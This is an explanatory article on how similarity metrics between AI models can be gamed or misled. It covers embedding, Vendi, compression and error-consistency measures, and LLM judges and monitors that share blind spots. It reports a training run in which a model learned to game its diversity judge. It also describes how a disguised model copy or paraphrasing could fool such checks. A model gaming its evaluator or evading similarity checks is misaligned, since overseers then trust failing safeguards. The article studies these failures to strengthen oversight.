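# Goodhart effects and manufactured diversity in measures of AI model similarity

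## What similarity metrics are for and how a measure of difference can mislead

A model similarity metric measures how alike two or more AI models behave, based on their outputs. Researchers and engineers use these metrics when they combine several models and want to know whether one is likely to catch another's mistakes. Most of the work concerns large language models. Some metrics compare the wording or meaning of what two models write, while others count the test questions that both models get wrong. A low similarity score is meant to show that the models fail on different occasions, but often it doesn't, and two models can even score low while making all the same mistakes.

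### Why people want models that fail separately

There are two common ways to combine models. In a panel, several models answer the same question and a rule such as majority vote settles the final answer. In a check, one model does the work and another reviews it. Researcher, a tool in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, has a setting for each. In Critique, OpenAI's GPT writes a report and Anthropic's Claude reviews it. In Model Council, GPT and Claude answer the same question and the user gets both reports. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reported a similar habit among some business leaders and called it "an accident waiting to happen". AI developers use models as checkers too. According to Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, language models now grade benchmarks, filter training data, supply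 reward signals for training and monitor deployed systems.

All of this helps only when the models fail on different questions. A majority vote corrects an error if most of the voters avoid it, and a reviewer catches only the errors it does not share. Gorbett and colleagues point out that when two models agree, nobody gets a warning, and the agreement looks the same whether both are right or both have made the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of them.

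People measure model similarity because names and suppliers are a poor guide to which models will fail separately. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, argue that a count of models, providers or model families reveals little about whether a system will fail all at once. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two of Meta's Llama models gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both erred, while random guessing would have produced a match in a third of them. One of those models derives from the other, which explains the overlap, but some other pairs also matched more often than expected, and accurate models shared more errors than weak ones.

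Similarity also distorts grading. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) had models grade each other's answers and found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, so barring a model from judging itself does not remove the bias. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, scored against an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% and Llama-3.1-70B got 51%.

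Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that hire from one pool of applicants. Each firm can use its own assessor or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either assessor. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does best by adopting the algorithm, but together they hire worse people than if both had kept their own assessors. The firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's runner-up, when an independent assessment might have found a better candidate. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, extended the argument to systems that share only some components. In their experiments, shared training data reliably made systems fail the same people, but a shared underlying model did so only sometimes. A buyer who knows that two systems share an underlying model therefore still has to measure how often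 they fail the same people.

### A model and its copy

For example, a test might have 1,000 questions, each with one right answer and three wrong ones, called distractors. Model A answers 700 correctly, so its accuracy is 70%. A supplier then offers model B, which is model A under another name and gives the same answer to every question.

Raw disagreement is the share of questions on which two models give different answers. It is zero for A and B, so a buyer who already has A gets no new answers by paying for B. A shared error is a question that both models get wrong. A and B have 300 shared errors and choose the same distractor on every one.

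Two models err independently if knowing that one missed a question doesn't change the probability that the other missed it. Suppose model C also has an accuracy of 70% but errs independently of A. It misses 30% of the questions A gets right and 30% of the questions A gets wrong, so both models miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the test, or 90 questions. If C spreads its wrong answers evenly over the distractors, it gives the same wrong answer as A on about 30 of those 90 questions and a different wrong answer on about 60. Exactly one of the models is right on another 420 questions, so their raw disagreement is about 48%.

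A general formula, which Gorbett and colleagues use for models that judge true-or-false claims, covers B and C alike:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 for independent models and 1 for an exact copy. For A and C, the second term is zero, so the joint failure rate is 9%. For A and B, the second term adds 21 percentage points, bringing the rate to 30%. Bommasani and colleagues express this contrast as the observed joint failure rate divided by the rate expected if the models were independent. This ratio is 1 for A and C and about 3.3 for A and B.

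The formula also explains why a real drop in similarity may do little to reduce joint errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, reading their verdicts from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the activations, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Much of the joint error came from the formula's first term, the models' individual error rates, which pairing across families does not change.

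Raw disagreement is also flawed because it depends heavily on accuracy. Goel and colleagues note that two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of the questions, because both are usually right. At 50% accuracy, the minimum drops to 25%. Strong models therefore look more alike on this measure than weak ones do. To correct for this, error consistency and CAPA, two metrics based on shared mistakes, subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce.

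If the supplier alters B so that it picks a wrong option on 150 of the questions A gets right, raw disagreement rises from zero to 15%, but the two models still share all 300 errors. Model D also disagrees with A on 15% of questions, but it shares only 225 of A's errors. It gets 75 of A's missed questions right, misses 75 that A gets right, and otherwise answers as A does.

| Second model | Right answers | Raw disagreement with A | Both wrong | Same wrong answer |
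|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, an exact copy of A | 700 | 0% | 300 | 300 |
| B, altered on 150 questions A gets right | 550 | 15% | 300 | 300 |
| D, a partly different model | 700 | 15% | 225 | 225 |
| C, an independent model | 700 | 48% | 90 | about 30 |

B's lower accuracy would reveal an alteration this crude, but raw disagreement would not distinguish B from D. Both disagree with A 15% of the time, although only D would ever correct one of A's mistakes.

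### Goodhart's law

The wider problem is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he wrote that any statistical pattern is liable to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) opens with the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

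*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. Each involves a goal and a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for the goal. For someone assembling a panel of models, the goal is models that fail separately, and the proxy is a high diversity score.

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest proxy value also selects for noise. If a team scores 200 pairs of models on a short test and picks the most different pair, that pair's score was probably partly luck, and the pair will look more alike on the next test. How much this hurts depends on the type of noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that a high score remains a fairly good sign when the noise follows a bell curve, but the very highest scores can go with worse results when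 the noise is prone to extreme values.

In the extremal variant, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the far end. Among ordinary models, more disagreement may go with fewer shared errors, but models that are guessing score near the top of the scale. In the causal variant, someone changes the proxy without changing the goal. Models from different developers tend to differ in both tone and errors, so an engineer can raise the difference score by instructing one model to change its tone, without making the models' errors any less alike.

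The adversarial variant requires another party with its own aims, such as a supplier who learns that the buyer rewards low similarity and tunes a copy of A until it passes. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish a supplier who already wanted to offload a cheap copy from one whose motive comes from the buyer's bonus for diversity. They call the second case a cobra effect, after a story, possibly a legend, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them.

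*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's earlier version of the list, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. The first objection has some merit, since a dishonest supplier could exploit noise, extremes or tone. Still, the variants call for different remedies. Fresh questions expose a lucky score, but they may do little against a supplier who has prepared the copy for questions of that kind.

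### Manufactured diversity, by accident and by design

Manufactured diversity is measured difference between models that does not make them less likely to fail together. The altered B is an example. The term applies whatever the motive. A supplier who disguises a copy produces manufactured diversity on purpose, but a team that ranks candidate models by a diversity score and buys the highest-ranked ones may end up with it in good faith, and so may a developer who rewards a model in training for giving varied answers.

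Most of the evidence is about metrics that fail without anyone trying to cheat. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the different solutions that a single model gives to a mathematics problem. On standard diversity metrics, light rewording was enough to make two solutions with the same method score as more different than two solutions with different methods. The paper also examined training that rewards this superficial diversity. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 16 correct solutions covered an average of 1.96 distinct methods before this training, 1.76 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and between 1.51 and 1.57 after training that also rewarded diversity. For a smaller model, two of the three diversity schemes did slightly better than ordinary training, but all three ended below the starting point. These results concern variety within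 one model, so they apply to differences between models only by analogy. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models directly and found a consistent result. At equal capability, pairs whose answers differed more in meaning shared about as many wrong answers as other pairs, or only slightly fewer.

There seems to be no public case of a supplier caught disguising a model to pass a similarity test, though a successful disguise would go unreported. The limited evidence of deliberate gaming comes from related problems. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) showed experimentally that a party free to choose or edit a model can get the answer it wants with almost no loss of accuracy. On four standard datasets about credit, income and rearrest, they could reverse the decision for all but one of the individuals they considered while keeping a standard measure of error within 1%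 of the original model's. An auditor who could only send queries to the edited model would not notice.

Mislabelled models are also sold commercially. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with the known response patterns of the model it is sold as. The audit does not establish intent, and these services sell cheap or unrestricted access, so they had no diversity score to improve.

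The closest parallel to a disguised copy is model piracy. According to *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026), people who steal a model commonly retrain it, prune it or train a new model to imitate it, so that ownership tests fail while accuracy holds up. Legitimate changes to a model's structure can also hide its origin. *FNF* (2026) gives the example of SOLAR-10.7B, which reuses the weights of Mistral-7B, extended from 32 layers to 48. CKA, a common measure of similarity between models' internal activity, failed to identify their common origin. Methods that could disguise a copy therefore already exist, and a buyer who pays for diversity would give sellers a reason to use them. It is not known whether anyone has yet done so.

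False difference, deliberate or not, has four main sources:

- Randomness: a model that answers partly by chance will disagree with its own copy.
- Rewording: two answers can differ in every sentence and contain the same mistake.
- Prompt wrappers: a persona or set of instructions placed around a shared model can change how it answers without changing what it gets wrong. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations carried about as much information as 2.6 independent voters, and a new prompt added little next to a new model family.
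- Easy questions: models can disagree where most models do well and still fail together on the hard questions, where a second opinion matters most.

Researchers disagree about what a metric should count to avoid these errors. Some compare what the models write, which requires no answer key and works on any task. Others count only shared mistakes and subtract the overlap that chance would produce. That correction is open to dispute, because unrelated models will still miss the hardest questions together, and its size depends on how one estimates difficulty. A third option is to measure how often the whole group fails together. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) treats the judges as a group and estimates that nine of them are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that two groups can have the same accuracies and the same correlation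 between every pair, and still differ in how often every model is wrong at once.

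## Comparing what models write, without an answer key

Much of what people ask a chatbot has no single right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, sorted a filtered set of short English queries from real conversations into 26,070 open-ended queries, such as requests for a slogan or a story, and 8,817 closed ones. A metric that counts shared mistakes needs an answer key, so it cannot handle the open-ended queries, which are about three-quarters of the total. A metric that compares the text of the answers works on both kinds.

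Label-free comparison is also cheap. A buyer needs only the models' outputs and can collect them on the prompts the models will face in use, without paying experts to write and mark a test. The method might also help with tasks for which nobody has written a test. If two models write alike because their developers trained them in similar ways, the resemblance should appear on almost any prompt, so comparing their answers to everyday questions could indicate shared errors on those tasks.

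That last benefit depends on the assumption that differences in text go along with differences in errors.

### Turning text into a score

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of likeness between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

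similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, and the bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. Vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and vectors at right angles have a similarity of 0. Embedding distance is 1 minus the similarity. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8 and a distance of 0.2. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more. To compare two models, a researcher gives both the same prompts, computes the similarity between one model's answers and the other's, and averages it over the prompts.

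The choice of embedding model determines what counts as a difference. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) found that an embedding of writing style was no use for measuring the diversity of topics in a set of texts. There are also many ways to turn a set of vectors into a single diversity score. The field has no standard measure, so *emb-diversity* (2026), a software tool from the same group, offers 22.

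One alternative to the average distance is the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology. Ecologists describe a habitat by its effective number of species, which is lower than the actual number if a few species dominate. The Vendi score does the same for a set of n answers:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of answers and arrange the results in an n × n table, K, with 1s on the diagonal.
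2. Divide every entry by n and find the eigenvalues of the resulting table, λ₁ to λₙ. These are n weights that add up to 1. A single large weight means that the answers are nearly all alike, and equal weights mean that they have nothing in common.
3. Compute the entropy of the weights, which is highest when they are equal, and take its exponential:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score is 1 if all n answers are identical and n if they are completely dissimilar. Two answers with a similarity of 0.8 have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 1.38, so they count as a little more than one distinct answer. Three answers, two of them identical and the third completely different, have weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 and a score of 1.89.

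As a set gains more kinds of answer, its Vendi score keeps rising while the average dissimilarity levels off. If a set contains four equally common and completely different kinds of answer, two answers drawn at random have an average dissimilarity of 0.75. With eight kinds, the average rises only to 0.875, but the Vendi score doubles from 4 to 8. Friedman and Dieng recommend using the score alongside a measure of quality, since it reflects only how varied the answers are. The score also differs from the effective number of votes. Five models could get a high Vendi score by writing five very different essays around the same false claim, but they would count as no more than one effective vote.

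Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items. They varied the number of topics in a set, how evenly the items were spread over the topics, and how far apart the topics were, and checked whether each measure put the sets in the right order. Six measures were close to perfect on all three counts on simulated vectors, but none was on real sentences from Wikipedia. On those sentences, the most common measure, the average distance between pairs, correlated with the true order only about half as strongly as on simulated data, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. The Vendi score reached an average correlation of 0.77 on the real sentences, and the best measure, Graph Entropy, reached 0.88. Some of these results changed with the embedding model. The benchmark tests variety of topic, so a good result does not establish that a measure can predict which models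 will make the same mistakes.

### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang and colleagues used average embedding similarity to compare more than 70 language models, 25 of which they discuss in detail. They chose 100 open-ended queries and collected 50 answers to each from every model, using settings that allow plenty of randomness. Even so, a single model's answers to the same query were usually alike, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

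Different models were almost as close to each other, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from different companies in different countries, scored 0.81. Both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. For each query, Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar of the 25 models' 1,250 answers. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if each model had its own distinct way of answering. They call this convergence an "Artificial Hivemind" and warn that combining several models may not produce real diversity if their training overlaps.

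It is hard to say how worrying a similarity of 0.8 is without knowing what score to expect from models that reason differently. For reference, Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated queries score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they note that this is not a matched baseline. Two answers to the same query share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they would score far higher than that whoever wrote them.

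In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter baseline from the answers of 43 of the original models. They measured the similarity between pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. When a language model sorted the answers by idea, these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70, and 20% scored above 0.8. When a clustering algorithm sorted them, the median was 0.72, and 32% scored above 0.8.

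Some convergence remains after this correction. In one of the original experiments, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. The finding that the most similar answers came from eight models is harder to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would be about 22 if it made no difference which model had written an answer, so eight is nearer to the result for fully distinct models. There is also no human baseline, because the team suspected that AI had written most of the small set of answers it collected from paid online participants, and left them out.

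The original paper's best-known example has a similar problem. Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers formed two clusters, one around "time is a river" and the other around "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original models' answers by content, they found the river in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The rest used many other rare images. The models did converge on one idea, perhaps even more than the two clusters suggest, but the plot of the embeddings misrepresented how they converged.

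Two answers to the same prompt score about 0.7 even when their ideas differ, so someone choosing models has only a narrow part of the scale for comparing content. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the similarity of two answers only modestly predicted whether they expressed the same idea.

### Rewording raises the score

The main objection to label-free comparison is that a change of wording can look like a change of substance. Schaeffer and colleagues showed this by asking 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, using several versions of the prompt. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery raised the effective rank (a close relative of the Vendi score) of the answers from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas, as labelled by a language model, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be due to chance.

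Under the strongest versions of the new prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. However, the share of answers it could not classify roughly doubled, so the real change in ideas is uncertain. The diversity score nearly tripled, though the count of ideas rose by no more than a fifth.

Mathematics allows a cleaner test because researchers can compare only correct solutions and look only at whether the methods differ. Lee and colleagues distinguish surface-level diversity (wording, notation and layout) from approach-level diversity (the strategies used to solve a problem). They define two solutions as taking different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently, or take different viewpoints, such as using coordinates instead of classical geometry.

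Lee and colleagues recruited 17 annotators with engineering backgrounds to judge 80 pairs of correct solutions to 20 problems. Two annotators judged each pair, and they agreed 80% of the time. Lee and colleagues settled the disagreements themselves, then compared the results with two common metrics, cosine distance between embeddings and bigram distance. Bigram distance is higher when the solutions share fewer two-word sequences.

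Both metrics sometimes rank pairs of solutions in the wrong order of diversity. In one example, solutions A and B both used the discriminant of a quadratic equation but differed in their algebra, while solution C used another method with notation much like B's. Both metrics rated A and B as more diverse than B and C, even though A and B used the same method.

The paper traces these errors to two causes. The first is material that nearly every correct solution contains, such as the restated problem, the standard setup and the formatting of the answer. This shared material made up 61.2% of the words for the median problem, and both metrics did worse on problems with more of it. The second is paraphrase, as discussed in the previous section. Changes as small as rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0 caused most of the paraphrase errors, and changing the whole layout as well made little further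 difference.

To repeat the test on a larger scale, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort solutions by approach. It agreed with the human labels on 85% of the pairs, and on 62 of the 64 pairs where the annotators had been unanimous. They then tested five metrics by giving each one two sets of four solutions and checking whether the set with more approaches got the higher score. The metrics were bigram distance, cosine distance, a second measure of word overlap, a count of distinct equations, and a metric that uses a language model to break each solution into steps.

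All five metrics were reasonably good at telling a set with one approach from a set with two, but much worse at telling two approaches from three, or three from four. If the same holds for comparisons between models, such metrics could identify a panel whose members all work the same way, but they would be poor at ranking panels that already look varied, which is the choice a buyer faces after ruling out the obvious duplicates.

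The distinction between surface and approach also matters for accuracy. Lee and colleagues gave models a plan for each approach and took a majority vote over 16 answers to each problem. When the answers covered four approaches instead of one, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 64.9% for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, and from 65.2% to 71.6% for GPT-4o-mini. Both votes used 16 answers, so the gain came from the variety of methods. This variety was within one model, but a panel needs the same sort of difference, and the surface metrics largely missed it.

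### What happens when a model is trained to look diverse

Lee and colleagues also found that training schemes that reward varied solutions left models with fewer distinct methods than before. When they repeated the training of the smaller model three times, the differences between these schemes and ordinary reinforcement learning were within run-to-run variation.

One of these schemes, DIVER, can reward differences in wording. Its own diversity score rose during training, and the team found that 80.6% of the increase came from greater variation among solutions that used the same approach. The model had mostly learned to write up the same methods in more ways, which is a clear case of manufactured diversity.

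To preserve variety, Lee and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model directly for using different approaches, but its solutions ended up less varied than after ordinary training. During training, a language model from the Qwen family grouped the correct solutions by approach, and solutions in smaller groups earned a larger reward. Variety was then measured with GPT-5.2, which played no part in the training. By that measure, 16 correct solutions covered between 1.43 and 1.50 approaches, depending on the reward formula, compared with 1.79 after ordinary training and 2.30 before any training.

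In the training run the paper details, the number of approaches fell by 18% by the Qwen judge's count and by 38% by GPT-5.2's. The model had learned to write solutions that used the same method but that the Qwen judge would place in separate groups. The experiment used only one small model, but Goodhart's law predicts this failure, and a supplier who knows which judge a buyer uses could exploit the same weakness.

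### Subtracting what shuffled text predicts

Tieman and Markou try to fix this differently, by comparing how two models produce text, on the theory that models that work in similar ways will also fail in similar ways. In principle, one could measure this similarity by the length of the shortest program that turns one model's answer into the other's. No one can compute that length in general, so Tieman and Markou approximate it with a file compressor.

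Compressors save space by exploiting patterns. If two texts share many patterns, a file that contains both will be only slightly larger than a file with one of them. The normalised compression distance (NCD) between texts x and y is

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

where C is the compressed size in bytes and xy is the two texts joined together. Suppose x compresses to 400 bytes, y to 500 and the joined text to 700. The distance is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. If the texts had no patterns in common, the joined text would take about 900 bytes and the distance would be 1. For two copies of the same text, it would be close to 0.

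This raw distance also depends on how long the answers are and which characters they contain, so a model that likes bullet points or emoji will look different from one that doesn't. To remove that effect, Tieman and Markou shuffle the bytes of every answer at random, 20 times over, and compute the distance between the shuffled versions. Shuffled text has the same length and characters as the original but none of its order. For each prompt, they then fit a straight line that predicts the raw distance from the shuffled distance across all pairs of models. A pair's score is the part the line fails to predict, averaged over the prompts:

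score = average of [NCD − (a + b × NCD of the shuffled text)]

Suppose that a = −2.1 and b = 3 for some prompt, and that two pairs of models both have a raw distance of 0.60. The first pair has a shuffled distance of 0.92, so the line predicts 0.66 and the score is −0.06. This pair's answers are more alike in structure than expected from their length and characters. The second pair has a shuffled distance of 0.89, so the line predicts 0.57 and the score is +0.03. In a real case from the paper, two pairs had nearly identical raw distances of 0.675 and 0.678, but their scores were −0.047 and +0.013.

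The line is fitted to whichever models are in the comparison, so a score of zero means that a pair is about as different as expected within that group, not that the two models are the same. Adding or removing models can change every pair's score.

### Does the compression score predict shared errors?

Tieman and Markou applied the method to 38 models, which form 703 pairs. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts from the Artificial Hivemind project. They then tested the same models on ten unrelated benchmarks with answer keys, covering subjects such as mathematics, science and general reasoning. For each pair, they measured how often the two models gave the same wrong answer, adjusted for chance. This design tests the central assumption of label-free comparison, because the score comes from one set of tasks and the errors from another.

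Pairs with higher scores shared fewer errors. The chance-adjusted rate of shared wrong answers averaged 0.167 in the fifth of pairs with the lowest scores and 0.086 in the fifth with the highest. The main result is the partial correlation between score and shared errors, which holds constant the models' accuracy and the embedding distance between their answers. It averaged −0.216 over the ten benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval of [−0.309, −0.122]. The correlation was negative on all ten and strongest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, at −0.452. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it was only −0.031.

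Compression distance had the expected negative correlation with shared errors only after a correction based on shuffled text. With accuracy held constant, the raw distance had a correlation of +0.101, so pairs that looked more different shared slightly more wrong answers. The distance between shuffled texts, which reflects differences in length and characters, had a correlation of +0.150. Those differences were therefore no sign that models in this group failed separately. After Tieman and Markou subtracted the effect of length and characters, the correlation became −0.148.

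The score also helped in choosing panels. Tieman and Markou selected the 200 panels with the highest Vendi scores from all 501,942 possible panels of five models, this time calculating the Vendi scores from compression scores instead of embeddings. They compared these with random panels of similar accuracy. Under majority vote, the selected panels gave 11.4 wrong and 72.4 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 wrong and 71.6 correct for the random panels. On the remaining questions, no answer won a majority. Choosing panels by embedding distance also removed some wrong answers, but fewer.

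Greater disagreement helped only when the voting rule let a majority outvote a shared error. When four of the five models had to agree, the selected panels answered fewer questions, and their answers were no more reliable.

### How far the repair holds

The effect is modest. A partial correlation of −0.216 corresponds to about 5% of the variation in how pairs rank on shared errors, after accounting for the other factors. The effect also depends on the embedding model and compressor used to measure it. The main analysis held meaning constant with MiniLM, a small embedding model. When Tieman and Markou used two stronger models instead, the correlation weakened to −0.128 and −0.106. Their preferred compressor, PPMd, predicts each byte from the bytes before it, while gzip mostly matches repeated phrases.

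| Compressor | MiniLM | text-embedding-3-small | Qwen3-Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPMd | −0.216 | −0.128 | −0.106 |
| CTW | −0.163 | −0.078 | −0.064 |
| bzip2 | −0.101 | +0.006 | +0.009 |
| gzip | −0.070 | +0.059 | +0.067 |

The association disappears with bzip2 or gzip and a stronger embedding. Tieman and Markou's explanation is that these compressors pick up less of the order in a text, which the score is meant to capture, and their tests on artificial sequences support this. Someone who ran the method with gzip, perhaps the most familiar of the four compressors, could easily conclude that it doesn't work.

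An adjusted version of the score gives more consistent results. Some models write unlike all the others, which raises the score of every pair they belong to. Tieman and Markou removed this per-model effect from the scores and made the same adjustment to shared errors. The correlation then stayed between −0.21 and −0.28 for every combination of compressor and embedding model. This makes it less likely that the original finding was an artifact of the tools, but the adjusted version answers the narrower question of whether two models share more errors than their individual tendencies would predict.

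All of this evidence comes from benchmarks with answer keys, because errors are hard to count without them. The strongest reason for using a label-free metric is that it can be used on open-ended tasks, but the study did not test whether the score predicts shared failures there. It also did not cover agents that use tools or exchange messages, which Tieman and Markou leave to future work.

The method also treats a model, its instructions and its sampling settings as a single unit. This suits a buyer who wants to know how a finished product behaves, but the buyer cannot tell from the score whether two products share an underlying model. If a supplier adds hidden instructions to a copy, the buyer sees only the combined effect of the model and the instructions. Tieman and Markou faced a minor version of this problem and removed 75 answers that contained more than 20 Chinese characters, so that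 a model's choice of language would not dominate the comparison.

The 200 panels selected by score were the most extreme 0.04% of all those available, and they still made fewer errors than the random ones. This is some reassurance against the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law, in which a high score reflects luck or stops meaning much at the far end of the scale. But nobody in the study was trying to game the score, since the 38 models were ordinary ones whose developers had no reason to care about the result.

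A supplier who did care about the score could start by paraphrasing its model's answers. The correction for shuffled text removes differences in length and characters but not in order, which paraphrasing changes. The two versions of the equation in Lee and colleagues' example, y = mx + b and mx − y + b = 0, contain almost the same characters. Shuffling would make them nearly indistinguishable, so the correction would hardly change and most of the difference between the unshuffled versions would count towards the score. A copy that rephrased all its answers this way might therefore appear to work differently from the original model while making all the same mistakes. No one has measured how far such rewriting would raise the score.

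## Counting only shared mistakes, corrected for chance

A copy of a model that rephrases its answers may look different on a text metric, but it still gets the same questions wrong. A second family of metrics therefore compares the models' mistakes, which requires an answer key but is unaffected by paraphrasing.

### Why accurate models look alike

Two accurate models agree mostly because both are right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* groups its 15 models by how often they choose the same option on 305 multiple-choice questions. The four most accurate models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2) form a tight cluster, even though they come from four different companies. The two weakest, Command R and Nova Lite, join the others last. The paper attributes the pattern to a "shared competence frontier" more than to shared training.

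Accuracy alone could produce much of this pattern, because strong models would cluster even if their errors were unrelated. Gemini got 90.5% of the questions right and Claude Opus 86.9%. Two independent models with those scores would choose the same option about 79% of the time, compared with about 40% for two independent models with the scores of Command R and Nova Lite.

Two models can independently reach the one right answer to a question, so agreement on it is weak evidence that they depend on each other. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) argue in *Beyond accuracy* that when two systems are usually right, their few errors are the most informative part of the comparison.

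### Error consistency

Geirhos and colleagues developed error consistency to compare image-recognition networks with people. For each question, the metric records only whether each model was right or wrong. The observed agreement is the share of questions on which both were right or both were wrong. If the models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and err independently, the expected agreement is

expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

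Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. (They give the same answer on at least 81%, because on the last 1% they may choose different wrong options.) The score is

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

The score divides the agreement beyond chance by the most it could be. If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of the questions, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Both models are then wrong on 5.5% of the questions, compared with the 1% expected by chance. A score of 1 means the models miss exactly the same questions, 0 means their errors overlap as much as those of independent models would, and a negative score means they overlap less. The formula is the same as Cohen's kappa, a 1960 statistic for agreement between human raters, but applied to whether each answer is right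 or wrong instead of to the answers themselves.

In the earlier example of a 1,000-question test, model A and its exact copy B have an error consistency of 1. A and the independent model C are both 70% accurate, and their observed and expected agreement are both 58%, so their error consistency is 0. Model D, which corrects 75 of A's errors and makes 75 new ones, scores 0.64 against A.

The original experiments showed that networks with different designs can still make similar errors. In one, people and networks classified pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. ResNet-50, a standard network, and CORnet-S, whose design was inspired by the brain, had an error consistency of 0.711. Pairs of people averaged 0.331, and ResNet-50 averaged only 0.068 with people. Geirhos and colleagues noted that combining such networks might help less than hoped.

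### CAPA

Goel and colleagues identified two gaps in error consistency. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement, so two models that are always wrong get a perfect score even if they never give the same answer. It also ignores the probabilities that models assign to each option. If one model gives an option a probability of 51% and another gives it 49%, they may choose different answers even though their probabilities are nearly the same. Goel and colleagues therefore compared metrics on three requirements.

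| Metric | Adjusts for accuracy | Separates different mistakes | Uses probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of identical answers | No | Yes | No |
| Cohen's kappa on the answers | No | Yes | No |
| Error consistency | Yes | No | No |
| Distance between probability distributions | No | Yes | Yes |
| CAPA | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CAPA, which stands for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, keeps the formula for k but redefines both of its inputs. The observed agreement is

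observed = average over questions of Σ q₁(o) × q₂(o)

where q₁(o) and q₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o. For each question, one multiplies the two probabilities for every option and adds up the products. The result is the chance that the models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities.

The expected agreement is

expected = m₁m₂ + (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

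where m₁ and m₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and n is the number of options. The first term is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and pick the same distractor, on the assumption that an independent model spreads its wrong answers evenly. With four options, two wrong answers then match a third of the time. Goel and colleagues chose an even spread because the labels of the options carry no meaning. "Option B" is a different answer on every question, so a model's overall preference for B does not indicate which wrong answers attract it.

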